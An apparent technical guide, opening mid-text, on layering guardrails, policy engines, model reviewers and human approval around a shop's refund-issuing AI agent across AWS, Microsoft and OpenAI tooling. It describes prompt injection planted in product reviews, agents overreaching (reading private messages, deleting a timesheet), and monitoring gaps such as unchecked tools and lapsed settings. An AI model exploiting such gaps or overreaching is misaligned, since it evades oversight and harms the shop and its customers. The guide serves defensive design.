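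Some of these approvals may have been sensible. One of the "overreaching" actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, and 88% of the people who judged every action allowed it. Without that call, their approval rate for overreaching actions falls from 40% to 32%. The other overreaching actions included reading private messages and permanently deleting an old timesheet, which are harder to defend.

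### Which actions merit a person's attention

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) suggests sorting actions by how much harm they could do and whether anyone could undo them. Software refuses the forbidden actions first, then allows the low-risk ones, and a person decides the rest. For the shop, that could mean:

| Action | Can the shop undo it? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
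| Look up an order or run a sandboxed report | Nothing to undo | Run |
| Refund £24 within the rules | Rarely, but the sum is small | Run, within the daily limit |
| Change a delivery address | Yes, until the parcel leaves | Run after a delay, and notify the customer |
| Refund £186 | Rarely | Ask a manager |
| Delete a customer's account | Only during a grace period | Ask a manager, then delay |
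| Change a supplier's bank account | Not once the shop has paid | Keep it out of the agent's tools |

The shop also has to count the approval requests. If the agent handles 200 refunds a day and 4% need approval, a manager reads eight, which is manageable. If the threshold fell to £10 and the number rose to 150, the manager would probably start approving them by habit, which could make the large refunds less safe.

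Sometimes the customer is a better person to ask than the manager. A customer with two open orders knows which one she wants to cancel, so the agent can show her both and have her choose. She is a poor judge of her own refund, though, because she has little reason to object if the agent offers her £186 for a £24 kettle.

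## Putting the layers together

An application that uses all of these checks has to decide which one runs first and what happens when one can't run. For a tool call, a sensible order is:

1. Read the hosted filter's result, and stop if the filter blocked the text, cut it short or never ran.
2. Run the cheap exact checks, such as the schema, the order record and the allow-lists for code.
3. Apply the permission rules.
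4. Call a model reviewer if the action needs one.
5. Ask a person if the rules require it.
6. Run the action within its limits.

The policy engine has to run after the harness has a valid order number, because it needs that number to look up earlier refunds. The manager's review comes after the policy engine so that the manager doesn't spend time on a refund that the rules forbid.

The order of the checks affects speed and cost more than safety. If an action must pass every check, the same actions get through in any order, unless a check changes the call. For example, if a filter masks a customer's name after the policy engine has approved the call, the tool receives a call the policy engine never examined. Checks that can change a call should therefore run before the checks that approve it.

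*Interventions*, a page in the documentation for the open-source agent toolkit Strands Agents, recommends putting fast checks first, because a denial skips all the later ones. When most calls are fine, this order saves little time, and most of the saving comes from deciding which actions need a reviewer. Suppose the shop's agent makes 1,000 calls, the exact checks stop 30 of them, and a model reviewer takes one second per call. Running the exact checks first saves 30 of the 1,000 seconds of review. If 800 of the calls are order lookups and the rules exempt lookups from review, the exemption saves 800 seconds.

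### The kettle refund and the coffee report

Here is how the correct £24 refund and the script that adds up a customer's coffee purchases would pass through the shop's checks:

| Step | £24 refund | Coffee report |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted filter | The stream has closed, and the filter returned a verdict for every category | The same |
| Exact checks | The call fits the schema, the order belongs to the customer, and £186 of her payment remains | The script parses, and every import, function and field is on the allow-lists |
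| Permission rules | The order arrived last week, has no earlier refund, and the amount is under £50 | The agent may run reports for a logged-in customer |
| Model reviewer | Compares the call with her message and with the kettle's price from the order record | Skipped, because the script can't change the shop's data |
| Person | Not needed | Not needed |
| Execution | The harness reserves £24, then pays it with a credential that can only make refunds | The script runs in a sandbox with only her orders, no network and a 20-second limit |
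| Result | The harness tells the agent that the payment went through | The harness scans the output and passes the total to the agent |

Refunds for the wrong amount stop at different steps. A refund of £1,860 fails the exact checks, and one of £186 waits for a manager. One of £42 reaches the reviewer, which can stop it only if the harness has supplied the kettle's price.

The allow-list rejects a script that calls `orders.delete`. A script that would run for an hour reaches the sandbox, which stops it at the time limit.

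### AWS's three checkpoints

A guardrail attached to a Bedrock conversation doesn't check tool calls or their results. In August 2026, AWS published a design that fills this gap with three checkpoints. AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* includes sample code built on *hooks*, functions that the toolkit runs automatically at set points in the agent's loop. Each hook sends text to the `ApplyGuardrail` call and acts on the answer:

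| Checkpoint | What the sample code checks | What it does after a block |
|---|---|---|
| Before the model | The user's latest message | Replaces the conversation with a notice that the guardrail blocked the request |
| Before each tool | Each text parameter of the call | Cancels the call |
| After each tool | The text of the result | Replaces the result with an error message |

AWS describes the first checkpoint as covering the user's message and data from other agents, tools and document collections. In the sample, the first checkpoint is narrower. It runs once, before the agent starts on a request, and the third checkpoint covers anything a tool returns later.

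The second checkpoint examines each text parameter separately and skips numbers. For the kettle refund, it would check "48213", "GBP" and "Kettle arrived cracked", but not 24.00. Skipping the amount matters little because a content filter can't evaluate it. AWS also suggests using schema checks and pattern matching at this point, and lists validated business logic among the things an agent should already have. The sample also skips lists and nested fields, so a tool that takes a list of messages would need extra code.

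The third checkpoint is most useful for tools that fetch text written by strangers. If a product review contains an instruction to the agent, the hook can remove the review before the agent reads it. The sample labels tool results as output, so Bedrock applies only the guardrail's output policies to them. A developer who wants the prompt-attack filter to check reviews should confirm that it runs on text labeled as output.

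This checkpoint can cause trouble with `issue_refund` because it runs after the payment has been made. If the guardrail blocks the payment service's reply, the agent receives an error for a refund that succeeded and may retry it. The rule against a second refund on the same order should block the retry. It would also help if the harness sent the agent a short fixed message, such as "Refund paid", instead of the payment service's text.

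A hook can apply to all tools or only to named ones, so the shop could use a strict guardrail for product reviews and a different one for customer records, which are supposed to contain names and addresses.

Microsoft's agent service has similar checkpoints, plus a fourth for the final reply. The two around tools are still in preview. When a tool call is blocked, the agent in AWS's sample receives a refusal message and can carry on, whereas Microsoft says its agent stops until the user sends something else. Stopping prevents repeated attempts, but it also means a single false block interrupts the customer's conversation.

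According to Microsoft's overview, a guardrail assigned to an agent completely replaces the guardrail on the agent's model. If the shop's model had a guardrail for customers' messages and a developer gave the agent a new one that covered only tool calls, the checks on customers' messages would stop.

The industry hasn't agreed on how many checkpoints an agent needs. In June, Microsoft (2026) proposed an open standard, the Agent Control Specification, with five: input, model, state, tool execution and output.

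### Permission rules that use a filter's score

Hooks are part of the agent's own program, so a developer can forget to attach one. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a version of these checks that runs outside that program. It uses a policy engine attached to a *gateway*, a service between agents and their tools. The gateway checks each call against rules written in Cedar before letting it through.

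AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives the example of a refund tool that only a user named John may use, and only for refunds of "$500 or less". But the rule tests whether the amount is less than 500, so it would refuse a refund of exactly $500. The mistake is harmless here, and testing the rule with amounts just below, at and just above the limit would reveal it.

Since June 2026, these rules can also use the results of a hosted filter, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026). The shop could adapt AWS's example to the refund tool like this, with the names of the tool and gateway shortened:

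```
forbid (principal,
        action == AgentCore::Action::"issue_refund",
        resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"shop-gateway")
when guardrails {
  BedrockGuardrails::ContentFilter(["VIOLENCE"], [context.input.reason])
    ["VIOLENCE"].confidenceScore.greaterThan(decimal("0.7"))
};
```

In *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies*, Jinno (2026) traced what happens when a request arrives. The gateway holds the request while the policy service sends the chosen field to `InvokeGuardrailChecks`, the AWS call that returns scores from 0 to 1. The policy service compares the score with the rule's threshold, and the gateway then either passes the request on or returns a 403 error naming the rule responsible.

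A forbid rule alone would block every refund, because this engine also refuses by default. Jinno therefore added a rule permitting everything, which was fine for a test. A shop that copied it would allow any tool call whose wording was inoffensive, including the £186 refund. The shop should instead permit `issue_refund` only within its limits and block individual calls based on the filter's score. AWS's refund example uses only the caller's identity and the amount. The shop's rule also depends on the delivery date, earlier refunds and fraud investigations. None of these appear in the call, so the refund tool would probably have to check them.

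Putting scores in rules lets each tool have its own threshold. A moderate prompt-attack score might be tolerable for an order lookup but not for a change of address. The gateway can also check for particular kinds of sensitive information, so one rule could block any script for `run_report` that contains an AWS access key.

However, the policy engine's decisions become less predictable. In Jinno's tests at a threshold of 0.2, the engine blocked the same Japanese threat in three out of four attempts, probably because the threat's score varied around that value.

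Jinno reports default thresholds of 0.2 for harmful content and sensitive information and 0.4 for prompt attacks, while AWS's own example uses 0.7. The score field is called `confidenceScore`, but AWS has described the harmful-content score from this call as a measure of severity, so the name is a poor guide to what a threshold of 0.7 means.

AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* recommends running a new rule on real traffic for days or weeks without enforcing it. The logs record the scores and how many decisions the rule would have changed. If that number stays at zero, the rule won't block the shop's current customers, but it might not catch an attack either. To check whether it does, the shop needs examples labelled as harmless or malicious. If no labelled set exists, AWS suggests sampling from the high, low and middle scores.

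Rules can also withhold a tool's or agent's output after an action. In Jinno's test, such a rule worked on complete replies but blocked every streamed reply, because the gateway couldn't evaluate text that arrived in pieces.

### How the errors combine

Each layer here can block an action, but none can clear an action that another has blocked. As layers are added, the miss rate can only fall or stay the same, and the false block rate can only rise or stay the same. In Claude Code's auto mode, by contrast, the reviewer's second stage can overrule the first stage's objection, so adding the second stage raises the miss rate.

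A bad action gets through two such layers only if both miss it. Let *m* be the first layer's miss rate, and *s* the share of those missed actions that the second layer also misses. The combined miss rate is:

*m* × *s*

Take a reviewer that misses 17% of bad actions, as auto mode did on cases of overreach, and an imaginary second check that misses 10%. The combined rate depends on how far their errors overlap. Everything in this table except the 17% is an assumption for illustration:

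| Overlap between the errors | Share of the first layer's misses that the second also misses | Combined miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Independent | 10% | 1.7% |
| Partial | 40% | 6.8% |
| Complete | 59% | 10% |

If the reviewer and the second check make independent errors, their combined miss rate is the product of their individual miss rates. If the reviewer misses everything the second check misses, the combined miss rate is 10%, the same as for the second check alone.

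Even unrelated checks are unlikely to be fully independent, because some actions are harder to judge than others. Suppose half of the bad actions are easy to judge, and the two checks miss 4% and 2% of them. The other half are hard, and the checks miss 30% and 18%. Their average miss rates are still 17% and 10%. But even if their errors are independent within each half, both checks miss about 2.7% of bad actions, instead of the 1.7% expected if they were fully independent.

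A comparison with the order record and a review of the conversation should overlap less than two models reading the same message.

The shop can measure the overlap by running both checks on the same bad actions, without stopping after the first block, and counting the actions that both miss. This requires many examples because auto mode missed only about nine cases in Anthropic's sample of overreach, and those nine would be the only evidence of how well another check catches what the reviewer misses. Multiplying published miss rates from two different tests is even less reliable, because the tests contain different actions.

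False blocks accumulate over a run as well as across layers. If a check wrongly stops a share *f* of acceptable calls, the chance of at least one false block in *n* calls is:

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

Auto mode's measured false block rate was 0.4% per call. At that rate, the chance of at least one false block is about 33% over 100 calls, but only about 2.4% in a refund conversation with six calls, so false blocks are a much more serious problem for a programming agent than for the shop. If five independent layers each had a false block rate of 0.4%, the chance over 100 calls would be about 87%.

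These figures assume that false blocks are spread evenly, but in practice they probably cluster in unusual tasks. A single layer would still average 0.4 false blocks per 100 calls, but fewer runs would have any, and those runs would have several.

An extra layer catches more dangerous calls but also blocks more acceptable ones. Suppose, under the same assumptions, that ten of the agent's 10,000 calls are dangerous. The reviewer misses 1.7 of them on average. A second check with a 10% miss rate and a 0.4% false block rate would catch about 1.5 of those if its errors were independent of the reviewer's, and would wrongly block about 40 acceptable calls. That is 26 false blocks for each extra dangerous call caught. If the errors overlapped completely, it would be 57. Either rate may be acceptable if a dangerous call could delete a database and a false block only makes the agent try once more,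 but it would be too high for order lookups.

### Delay and cost

Microsoft estimates that each checkpoint in its agent service adds about 50 to 100 milliseconds, depending on the text's length and the number of active controls. A simple refund passes six checkpoints: the customer's message, the order lookup and its result, the refund call and its result, and the final reply. That adds 0.3 to 0.6 seconds, which a customer would hardly notice. A programming agent that made 100 tool calls one after another would pass 202 checkpoints, which would add 10 to 20 seconds.

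AWS's sample hook checks the refund's three text parameters one at a time, so it could be slower than expected from the number of checkpoints. Model reviewers usually add more delay, and the one in Yang's tests took over a second per action.

AWS charges by the length of the text and the number of safeguards. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock pricing* defines a *text unit* as up to 1,000 characters, so a text of 5,600 characters counts as six. AWS charges separately for each type of policy the guardrail uses:

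cost = text units × the sum of the prices for each policy

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%* (2024) set the price of content filters and denied topics at $0.15 each per 1,000 text units. Checking that text with both would cost 6 units × 2 policies × $0.00015, or $0.0018. Prices vary by region and tier. AWS's European Sovereign Cloud charges about €0.26 per 1,000 units for each policy, and word filters and pattern matching are free there.

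A short text is billed as a full unit, so when the sample hook sends "GBP" on its own, those three letters cost as much as 1,000 characters. Checking the refund's three parameters separately with both policies would cost $0.0009, compared with $0.0003 if the harness joined them into one text. At 1,000 refunds a day, joining them would save 60 cents a day. If an agent read 100 documents of 20,000 characters each, checking them would cost about 60 cents in a single run.

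For the shop, then, delay matters more than price. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* explains that Bedrock evaluates a guardrail's policies on the input in parallel, so an extra policy adds to the bill but may hardly affect the delay. According to the same page, if the guardrail blocks a prompt, the customer pays for the check but not for the model. If it blocks a reply, the customer pays for the model and for the checks on both the prompt and the reply.

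### Checks that run alongside the agent

A developer can reduce the delay a check adds by running it while the model is working. OpenAI's software for building agents can check the user's message either before the main agent starts or while it runs. OpenAI recommends the first option, a *blocking* check, when starting the agent would be costly or risky. It recommends the second, a *parallel* check, when low delay matters more than avoiding work that the application may have to throw away.

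That is a reasonable trade when the work is only text. The shop's agent can also pay money, and a fast tool may finish before a slow check does. Suppose a check takes 800 milliseconds to detect a prompt attack, and the times for the agent are as follows:

| Time | Agent | Parallel check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | The model starts writing | Starts |
| 500 ms | The model finishes the refund call | Still running |
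| 510 ms | The harness sends the call to the payment service | Still running |
| 700 ms | The payment service transfers the money | Still running |
| 800 ms | The harness stops the agent | Reports an attack |

TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway for model requests, cancels a request as soon as a parallel check fails. This saves the cost of an unwanted reply, but it can't undo a tool call that has already run. For example, stopping an agent at 800 milliseconds doesn't recover money it has already sent.

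The harness can instead run the check in parallel with the model and wait for the verdict only before running a tool that changes something, so order lookups needn't wait. In this example, the harness would send an acceptable refund after about 800 milliseconds. With a fully blocking check, it would send the refund after about 1,310 milliseconds, because the model wouldn't start until the check had finished.

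A check that alters the text can't run in parallel with the model, because the model needs the altered version. If the shop masks card numbers in customers' messages, it has to do so first and accept the delay.

OpenAI's checks on user input run only for the first agent in a chain, and its output checks only for the agent that writes the final answer. OpenAI therefore advises developers to put validation next to any tool that affects the outside world. For the shop, that means the function that calls the payment service should run only after every required check has returned a verdict.

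### When a check can't run

Whether a check should fail open or closed depends on what the action could do without it. The shop might choose the following:

| What is unavailable | Action | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted content filter | Answering a question about opening hours | Continue |
| Hosted content filter | Refund | Hold the refund until the filter recovers |
| Policy engine or order database | Refund or order lookup | Stop |
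| Model reviewer | Refund | Ask a member of staff |
| Log used for finding software faults | Anything | Continue |
| Record of the day's total refunds | Refund | Stop |

The last two rows are both records, but the daily spending limit depends on only one of them. If the harness kept paying refunds without recording them, the limit would stop working.

The Strands Agents toolkit lets developers choose what happens when each check raises an error. It can fail the entire request (the default), deny the action, or carry on as if the check had passed. The simpler hooks in AWS's three-checkpoint sample have no such setting, so if Bedrock is unreachable, the error ends the run. That is safe before a tool runs, but at the third checkpoint the conversation could end just after a refund, before the agent has told the customer.

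Failing closed makes the shop depend on every check being available. If a refund needs four services that each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently, refunds would stop about 0.4% of the time, or nearly three hours a month. These figures are illustrative, but the possibility of such outages is a good reason to hold a refund for later instead of telling the customer the shop has refused it.

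The harness also has to distinguish a check that rejected the content from one that didn't run. The gateway described in MuleSoft's *A2A v1 Bedrock Guardrails Policy* returns a 403 error when content breaks a rule. If the call to Bedrock fails, it returns a 503 error, unless the developer has set it to fail open. The agent might correct its call after a 403, but a 503 doesn't indicate a problem with that call, so the harness should repeat the check without involving the agent.

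AWS's *Using the API* gives similar advice for `InvokeGuardrailChecks`. The application should retry with *exponential backoff*, waiting longer after each failure, if it has sent too many requests or the service is temporarily unavailable. A developer needs to fix a malformed request or a missing permission.

An error may be permanent even when it comes with a prompt to retry. When Jinno wrote one rule to cover two models, the gateway refused every request to one of them, with a message that ended "Please retry". Retrying would not have helped, but the fault disappeared when Jinno wrote a separate rule for each model. The harness should therefore give up after a few attempts and alert somebody.

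Blocked actions also need a limit, because each new attempt gives a bad action another chance to get through. If the layers together miss 1.7% of bad attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one gets through is about 5% after three attempts and about 50% after 40. Strands Agents sets no limit on how often a check can send the model back to revise its reply, so the developer has to count. The harness should keep the count for each customer account as well as for each conversation, or somebody could reset it by starting a new chat.

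Some blocked actions aren't worth retrying. The agent can add a missing currency code, but no rewording will make a refund acceptable while the account is under a fraud investigation. The harness can mark each block as correctable or final and end the attempt after a final one.

The payment itself is the most dangerous step to retry. If the payment service doesn't respond, the harness can't determine whether the customer has received her £24. It should give each refund a unique identifier before the first attempt and reuse it for every retry. A payment service that supports such identifiers will recognise the repeat and return the original result instead of paying twice. If the service doesn't support them, the harness should look up the payment's status or pass the case to a member of staff.

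## Where the layers leave gaps

A miss rate describes only the actions that a check examines. *Coverage* is the share of an agent's actions that pass through a check at all. If coverage is *c* and the checks miss a share *m* of the bad actions they examine, the overall miss rate is:

(1 − *c*) + *c* × *m*

Suppose the shop's layers together miss 1.7% of the bad actions they check, but 5% of the agent's actions never reach them. If bad actions are as likely as any others to fall in that 5%, the overall miss rate is about 6.6%. A better reviewer that halved the layers' misses would reduce it only to 5.8%, while checking every action would reduce it to 1.7%.

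Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) found in *guardscope* that combining controls can add information about the actions they check without covering any more actions. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions left a gap in April because it covered the website but not the API.

Some suppliers publish what their products cover, which makes gaps easier to find. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit defines eight points for checking an agent. According to agentgateway (2026), its gateway handles four of them, before and after each model call and each tool call. The developer needs other software for the other four, which are the user's input, the final output, and the start and end of a session.

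### Where checks run in OpenAI's Agents SDK

The OpenAI Agents SDK, the company's software for building agents, has three kinds of check:

| Check | When it runs | What it doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|
| Input | On the user's message, for the first agent in the chain | Text that one agent passes to the next |
| Output | On the final answer, for the agent that writes it | Anything earlier agents wrote |
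| Tool | Before or after each call to a function tool it is attached to | Other tools |

Suppose the shop splits its support agent in two. A front-desk agent talks to the customer and hands refund requests to a refund agent, which then answers the customer directly. An input check on the refund agent wouldn't run, because that agent isn't first in the chain. An output check on the front-desk agent wouldn't run either, because the refund agent writes the final answer. If the developer had attached only these two checks, the conversation would go unchecked.

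A check attached to `issue_refund` runs whenever any agent calls that tool. It can allow the call, reject it with a message, or stop the run with an error. A check that runs after the tool can only withhold the result. API7's *Guardrails* describes the same limit in another company's gateway.

OpenAI's *Guardrails* says tool checks don't apply to tools OpenAI hosts, or to the SDK's built-in tools for operating a computer, running shell commands and editing files. If a developer replaced `run_report` with the built-in shell tool, the check on `run_report` would no longer apply, and nobody would notice if the agent kept producing correct reports. Keeping code execution behind the shop's own function tool avoids this. If an agent needs a shell, OpenAI recommends pausing for approval before sensitive commands. For security work, it also recommends separate limits on files, networks and identities.

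Two other defaults can surprise developers. Input checks run in parallel with the agent unless the developer sets `runInParallel` to `false`. Applications built with the SDK don't inherit the automatic reviewer from Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, so a team used to that reviewer has to build its own.

### Microsoft Foundry's four checkpoints

Microsoft Foundry is a platform for building and running models and agents. A Foundry guardrail can check text at four points: the user's input, the tool call, the tool's response and the final output. For a model used without an agent, Microsoft offers only the input and output checks. Foundry guardrails cover agents built in the Foundry Agent Service, but not agents that a company has only registered with Foundry.

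The two tool checkpoints also work only with tools that support them. An April 2026 version of Microsoft's documentation lists eight supported tools, including two for Bing searches, one for SharePoint and one for services described with OpenAPI. A developer can configure a tool-call control for an agent that uses other tools, but the control has no effect on those tools.

For example, the shop could connect `issue_refund` through OpenAPI, a standard way to describe a web service, and Foundry could scan its calls. If a developer later moved the function to a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, the scan might stop because MCP isn't on the April list. Microsoft may have added it since, so the shop should check the current list and then test the tool.

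Some controls don't work on agents. One is *spotlighting*, which marks outside text so that the model can more easily distinguish it from instructions. According to Microsoft's overview, spotlighting has no effect on agents, but according to its guided set-up, the set-up will enable spotlighting for any agent that calls external tools. A developer who follows the guided set-up could rely on a defence that isn't running. Testing the finished agent gives better evidence of whether spotlighting works than either page.

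Microsoft introduced the tool checkpoints as a public preview in late 2025, and its June 2026 documentation still marked them as previews. *What's new in Microsoft Foundry* (Brady, 2026), a summary of the company's November releases, lists guardrails with custom rules as a private preview and doesn't include the tool checkpoints among the features that became generally available. The checkpoints appear to remain in preview, so the shop can use them as an extra layer but shouldn't rely on them to keep refunds safe.

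### When an agent's guardrail replaces the model's

Microsoft uses a filter for violent content to illustrate how an agent's guardrail replaces its model's:

| Text | Model's violence setting | Agent's violence setting | What Foundry does |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | High | Low | Scans at Low |
| Tool call | Not available | None | Doesn't scan |
| Tool response | Not available | None | Doesn't scan |
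| Final answer | High | Low | Scans at Low |

A model's guardrail can't scan tool calls or tool responses, so the gap in the two middle rows would exist even without the replacement. To close it, the developer has to add a violence control to the agent's guardrail at both tool checkpoints and then confirm that each tool supports it.

An unscanned threat in a refund's `reason` field would be unpleasant, but it wouldn't change the payment. An unscanned prompt injection matters more. If the agent's guardrail checks only customers' messages, a product review with planted instructions can reach the agent unscanned. The shop also needs the indirect-attack control on tool responses.

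The agent's Low setting blocks more than the model's High setting, although Microsoft's labels suggest the opposite. The overview and Microsoft's page on severity levels both call Low the "least restrictive" setting and High the "most restrictive". An older Microsoft page calls filtering low, medium and high severity the "strictest" configuration.

The contradiction extends to Microsoft's advice. It tells developers to start with a restrictive configuration by choosing higher severity thresholds, then adjust downward. A developer who followed this would start with the setting that blocks the least. The overview's troubleshooting section also suggests that a High setting may be causing false alarms, but changing it to Low would probably cause more.

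All the pages agree on which grades each setting catches, so the labels are probably wrong. A developer can confirm this on a test agent with sample sentences from Microsoft's own severity tables:

| Low-severity sample | Medium-severity sample | High-severity sample | Likely threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Low |
| Allowed | Blocked | Blocked | Medium |
| Allowed | Allowed | Blocked | High |
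| Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | The filter may not be running |

The third sample is necessary because a High setting and a missing filter give the same result on the first two. The test has to use a separate agent because, according to the overview, agents don't support recording a finding without blocking.

### Actions that change after a check

A check is useful only if the harness runs the same action the check examined. Programmers call a mismatch a *time-of-check to time-of-use* fault.

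A script can be replaced by accident between the check and the run. Suppose the harness saves each script for `run_report` as `report.py`, checks the file and then runs it in the sandbox. If two customers ask for reports at the same time, the second script may overwrite the first after the check. The sandbox then runs a script that hasn't passed the check, perhaps with the wrong customer's orders.

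The remedy is to make one fixed copy of the action and use it throughout:

```python
action = freeze(call)          # tool, version and parameters
for check in checks:
    check(action)              # a check may refuse, but not edit
run(action)                    # the same copy, not the original file
```

If a check needs to change the action, the harness should make a new copy and restart the checks. OpenAI similarly advises giving reviewers of security work the exact proposed action and only the context needed to judge it.

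The facts behind an approval can change even when the action stays the same. The policy engine may approve the kettle refund a second before a colleague opens a fraud investigation on the account. The harness can reduce this risk by repeating the quick checks just before payment. If the account's status is in the same database as its refunds, the step that reserves the refund can check the status too.

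### Harmless steps that do harm together

When a kettle arrives cracked, the shop's rules allow either a replacement or a £24 refund. If the agent issues both, each call passes its own checks, and the customer receives a new kettle as well as the £24.

A check can catch this only if it has a record of earlier steps. The shop could allow one remedy per damaged item and store refunds and replacements in the same record. That record should be tied to the order rather than the conversation, because the customer may ask for the replacement on Monday and the refund on Thursday, and a different agent might handle the second request.

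Developers can write such a rule only for combinations they have thought of. Toyoda and colleagues mention two systems that take a broader approach. ShieldAgent extracts safety rules from policy documents and checks sequences of actions against them. AgentFlow's rules follow data as it moves between steps.

Tracking where data goes is useful when the harm is a disclosure. Suppose an employee's agent reads a list of customers' addresses, writes a summary and emails it to a courier. Reading the list and emailing the courier are both normal. The harness could mark the summary as containing customer data because the agent wrote it after reading the list. A rule could then require approval before anything with that mark leaves the company.

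The drawback is that marks spread. In a long session, the agent writes almost everything after reading some customer data, so the rule may require approval for harmless messages too. Starting a new session for each task keeps the marks more meaningful and makes the approval prompt easier to read, because there are fewer earlier steps to explain. Even a good detector will miss some combinations, as Hossain and colleagues' detector did in about one case in nine.

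### Checks with the same weakness

Foundry's four checkpoints can share the same errors because, wherever the developer enables harmful-content detection, they use classifiers from one Microsoft service, Azure AI Content Safety. Microsoft trained and tested its text classifiers on eight languages, which don't include Polish. If a classifier misclassifies a Polish threat in a customer's message, it may also misclassify the same words in a tool call and in the final answer.

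Microsoft advises developers to test the filters on their own material. The shop could have Polish speakers label a few hundred old messages, run them through the filter, and compare its errors with those on English messages. For refunds, checking the amount against the order record would help more, because that check works the same in any language.

Checks can also fail together when they rely on the same data. In the shop, the policy engine and the model reviewer both get the kettle's price from the order record. If a faulty import changed that price to £42, both would accept a £42 refund because it matched the record. Comparing the price with the invoice the customer received would reveal the error, unless the import had changed the invoice too.

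Toyoda and colleagues recommend combining controls at different layers, such as checks in the harness and monitoring by the operating system. Each can cover gaps in the other because they have access to different information. The harness can match a tool call to a customer, while the operating system can record what a program did to a file without relying on the agent's report.

### Settings that lapse

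A guardrail can stop applying without anyone deciding to remove it. In Foundry, the result depends on the kind of agent and on which setting is missing:

| Situation | Guardrail that applies |
|---|---|
| An ordinary agent has no custom guardrail | The model's |
| A developer removes an agent from a custom guardrail | Microsoft's default |
| A hosted agent has no guardrail setting | None |
| A hosted agent has the setting but names no policy | Microsoft's default |
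| A single request to a model names another guardrail | The named one, for that request |

The third row is the most dangerous. It concerns *hosted agents*, which developers supply as packaged programs for Foundry to run. If a developer rewrites a hosted agent's deployment file and leaves out the guardrail setting, the next version runs without a content filter. Someone familiar with ordinary agents might reasonably expect it to use the model's filter.

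Microsoft's *Add a content safety guardrail to a hosted agent* describes two checks for this. The developer can read the setting back from the deployed agent to confirm that it names the right policy. They can then send a prompt that the policy should block and confirm that Foundry returns a 400 error with the code `content_filter`. Both are easy to automate, so the shop could run them after each deployment and restore the previous version if either fails.

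The test prompt should take the same route as a customer's message. On Microsoft's question-and-answer forum, a developer reported that a custom filter worked in the portal's test panel but not when an agent on the older version of Foundry called the same model. The reply suggested that the older agent service might not be applying the filter consistently.

A guardrail may also be running without enforcing its decisions. Databricks, which sells a data and AI platform, offers a dry-run mode that only records the verdict, as Bedrock's detect mode does. If nobody turns on enforcement after a trial, the guardrail will keep logging correct verdicts without blocking anything. A deployment test should therefore confirm both that the guardrail flagged the text and that the application stopped it.

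Changes to tools need the same attention. If the shop routes MCP tools through a Foundry gateway, a developer who enters a server's direct address during a repair could bypass the gateway's rules while the tool keeps working. Microsoft recommends confirming that each tool's address points to the gateway and that the gateway logs a request when the agent calls the tool.

The agent's purpose can change too. Foundry's guided set-up recommends controls based on answers about whether an agent handles sensitive data, calls external tools or takes actions with real consequences. If the shop's agent began by answering questions about opening hours and later gained `issue_refund`, those answers would be out of date. Microsoft suggests running the set-up separately for each agent and updating the configuration as its use changes. New guardrail assignments take effect immediately, so the shop should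 try them on a non-production agent first and repeat its measurements afterwards.

### Testing that every tool triggers its check

In DZone's *AI Coding Agent Guardrails*, the developer Markus Eisele describes a coding agent that was meant to edit an application's source code and tests but leave its configuration alone. A small program was supposed to check the location of every edit, but it never ran. The agent made the requested changes, and the application's test passed.

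The tool records then showed that neither edit had gone through the check. Eisele had attached the check to the `write_file` tool, but the agent had used `apply_diff`, which can also change files. Nothing harmful happened, so the gap was not visible in the finished work.

Eisele extended the check to four editing tools. It then failed closed, blocking an edit to a permitted file, because the tool's parameters weren't in the field Eisele expected from the documentation. Eisele changed the check to accept several formats, and the permitted edits went through. The check still didn't cover shell commands, a gap Eisele accepted for a small experiment.

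A coverage test therefore needs acceptable calls as well as forbidden ones. If Eisele had tested the second version only with forbidden edits, it would have passed by blocking everything. For the shop, the test could have four steps:

1. List every tool the running agent has, including built-in ones.
2. In a test environment, send each tool a call that its check must refuse.
3. Confirm that the check recorded a refusal and that the tool changed nothing.
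4. Send each tool an acceptable call, then confirm that the check allowed it and the tool ran once.

For `issue_refund`, the forbidden call could be for £1,860 on a test order, and the acceptable one for £24. Sending these calls directly through the harness makes the results repeatable, because the test doesn't depend on getting a model to choose a particular tool. A few tests with the model are still useful because they may show it using a tool that nobody put on the list.

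Toyoda and colleagues use a similar safeguard in guardscope, their software for measuring coverage. Before each measurement, guardscope sends an action that the policy must refuse. It starts measuring only after the control has refused the action and recorded the refusal, because a control may not be ready as soon as its program starts.

guardscope then compares the control's records with what the operating system observed. It counts an action as refused only if the effect is absent, so a refusal in the log isn't enough. The shop can make the same comparison every night with the payment service's records, matching them to its own by each refund's unique identifier:

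| Harness's log | Payment service shows a refund | Payment service shows no refund |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed | Normal | The payment failed or is still pending |
| Refused | The refusal didn't hold | Normal |
| No record | The refund went out unchecked | No evidence of an action |

Suppose the payment service lists 212 refunds for the day, and the harness's log has a matching approval for 205 of them. The other seven had no recorded check, so coverage was 96.7%. Staff may have made some of the seven by hand. Giving the agent its own credential for the payment service would let the shop distinguish those from the agent's refunds.

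For other tools, the shop can compare the agent's emails with the mail server's log, and its file edits with the files that changed. Where the agent's own report is the only evidence of an action, a sandbox or a narrower credential is a safer way to close the gap.

The comparison reveals an unchecked action only after it has happened, and it doesn't show whether a check's decision was right. A refund of £42 for the £24 kettle would appear as "Allowed" and "Normal" if every check had missed the error. The shop would have to compare a sample of approved refunds with customers' messages to find the error.
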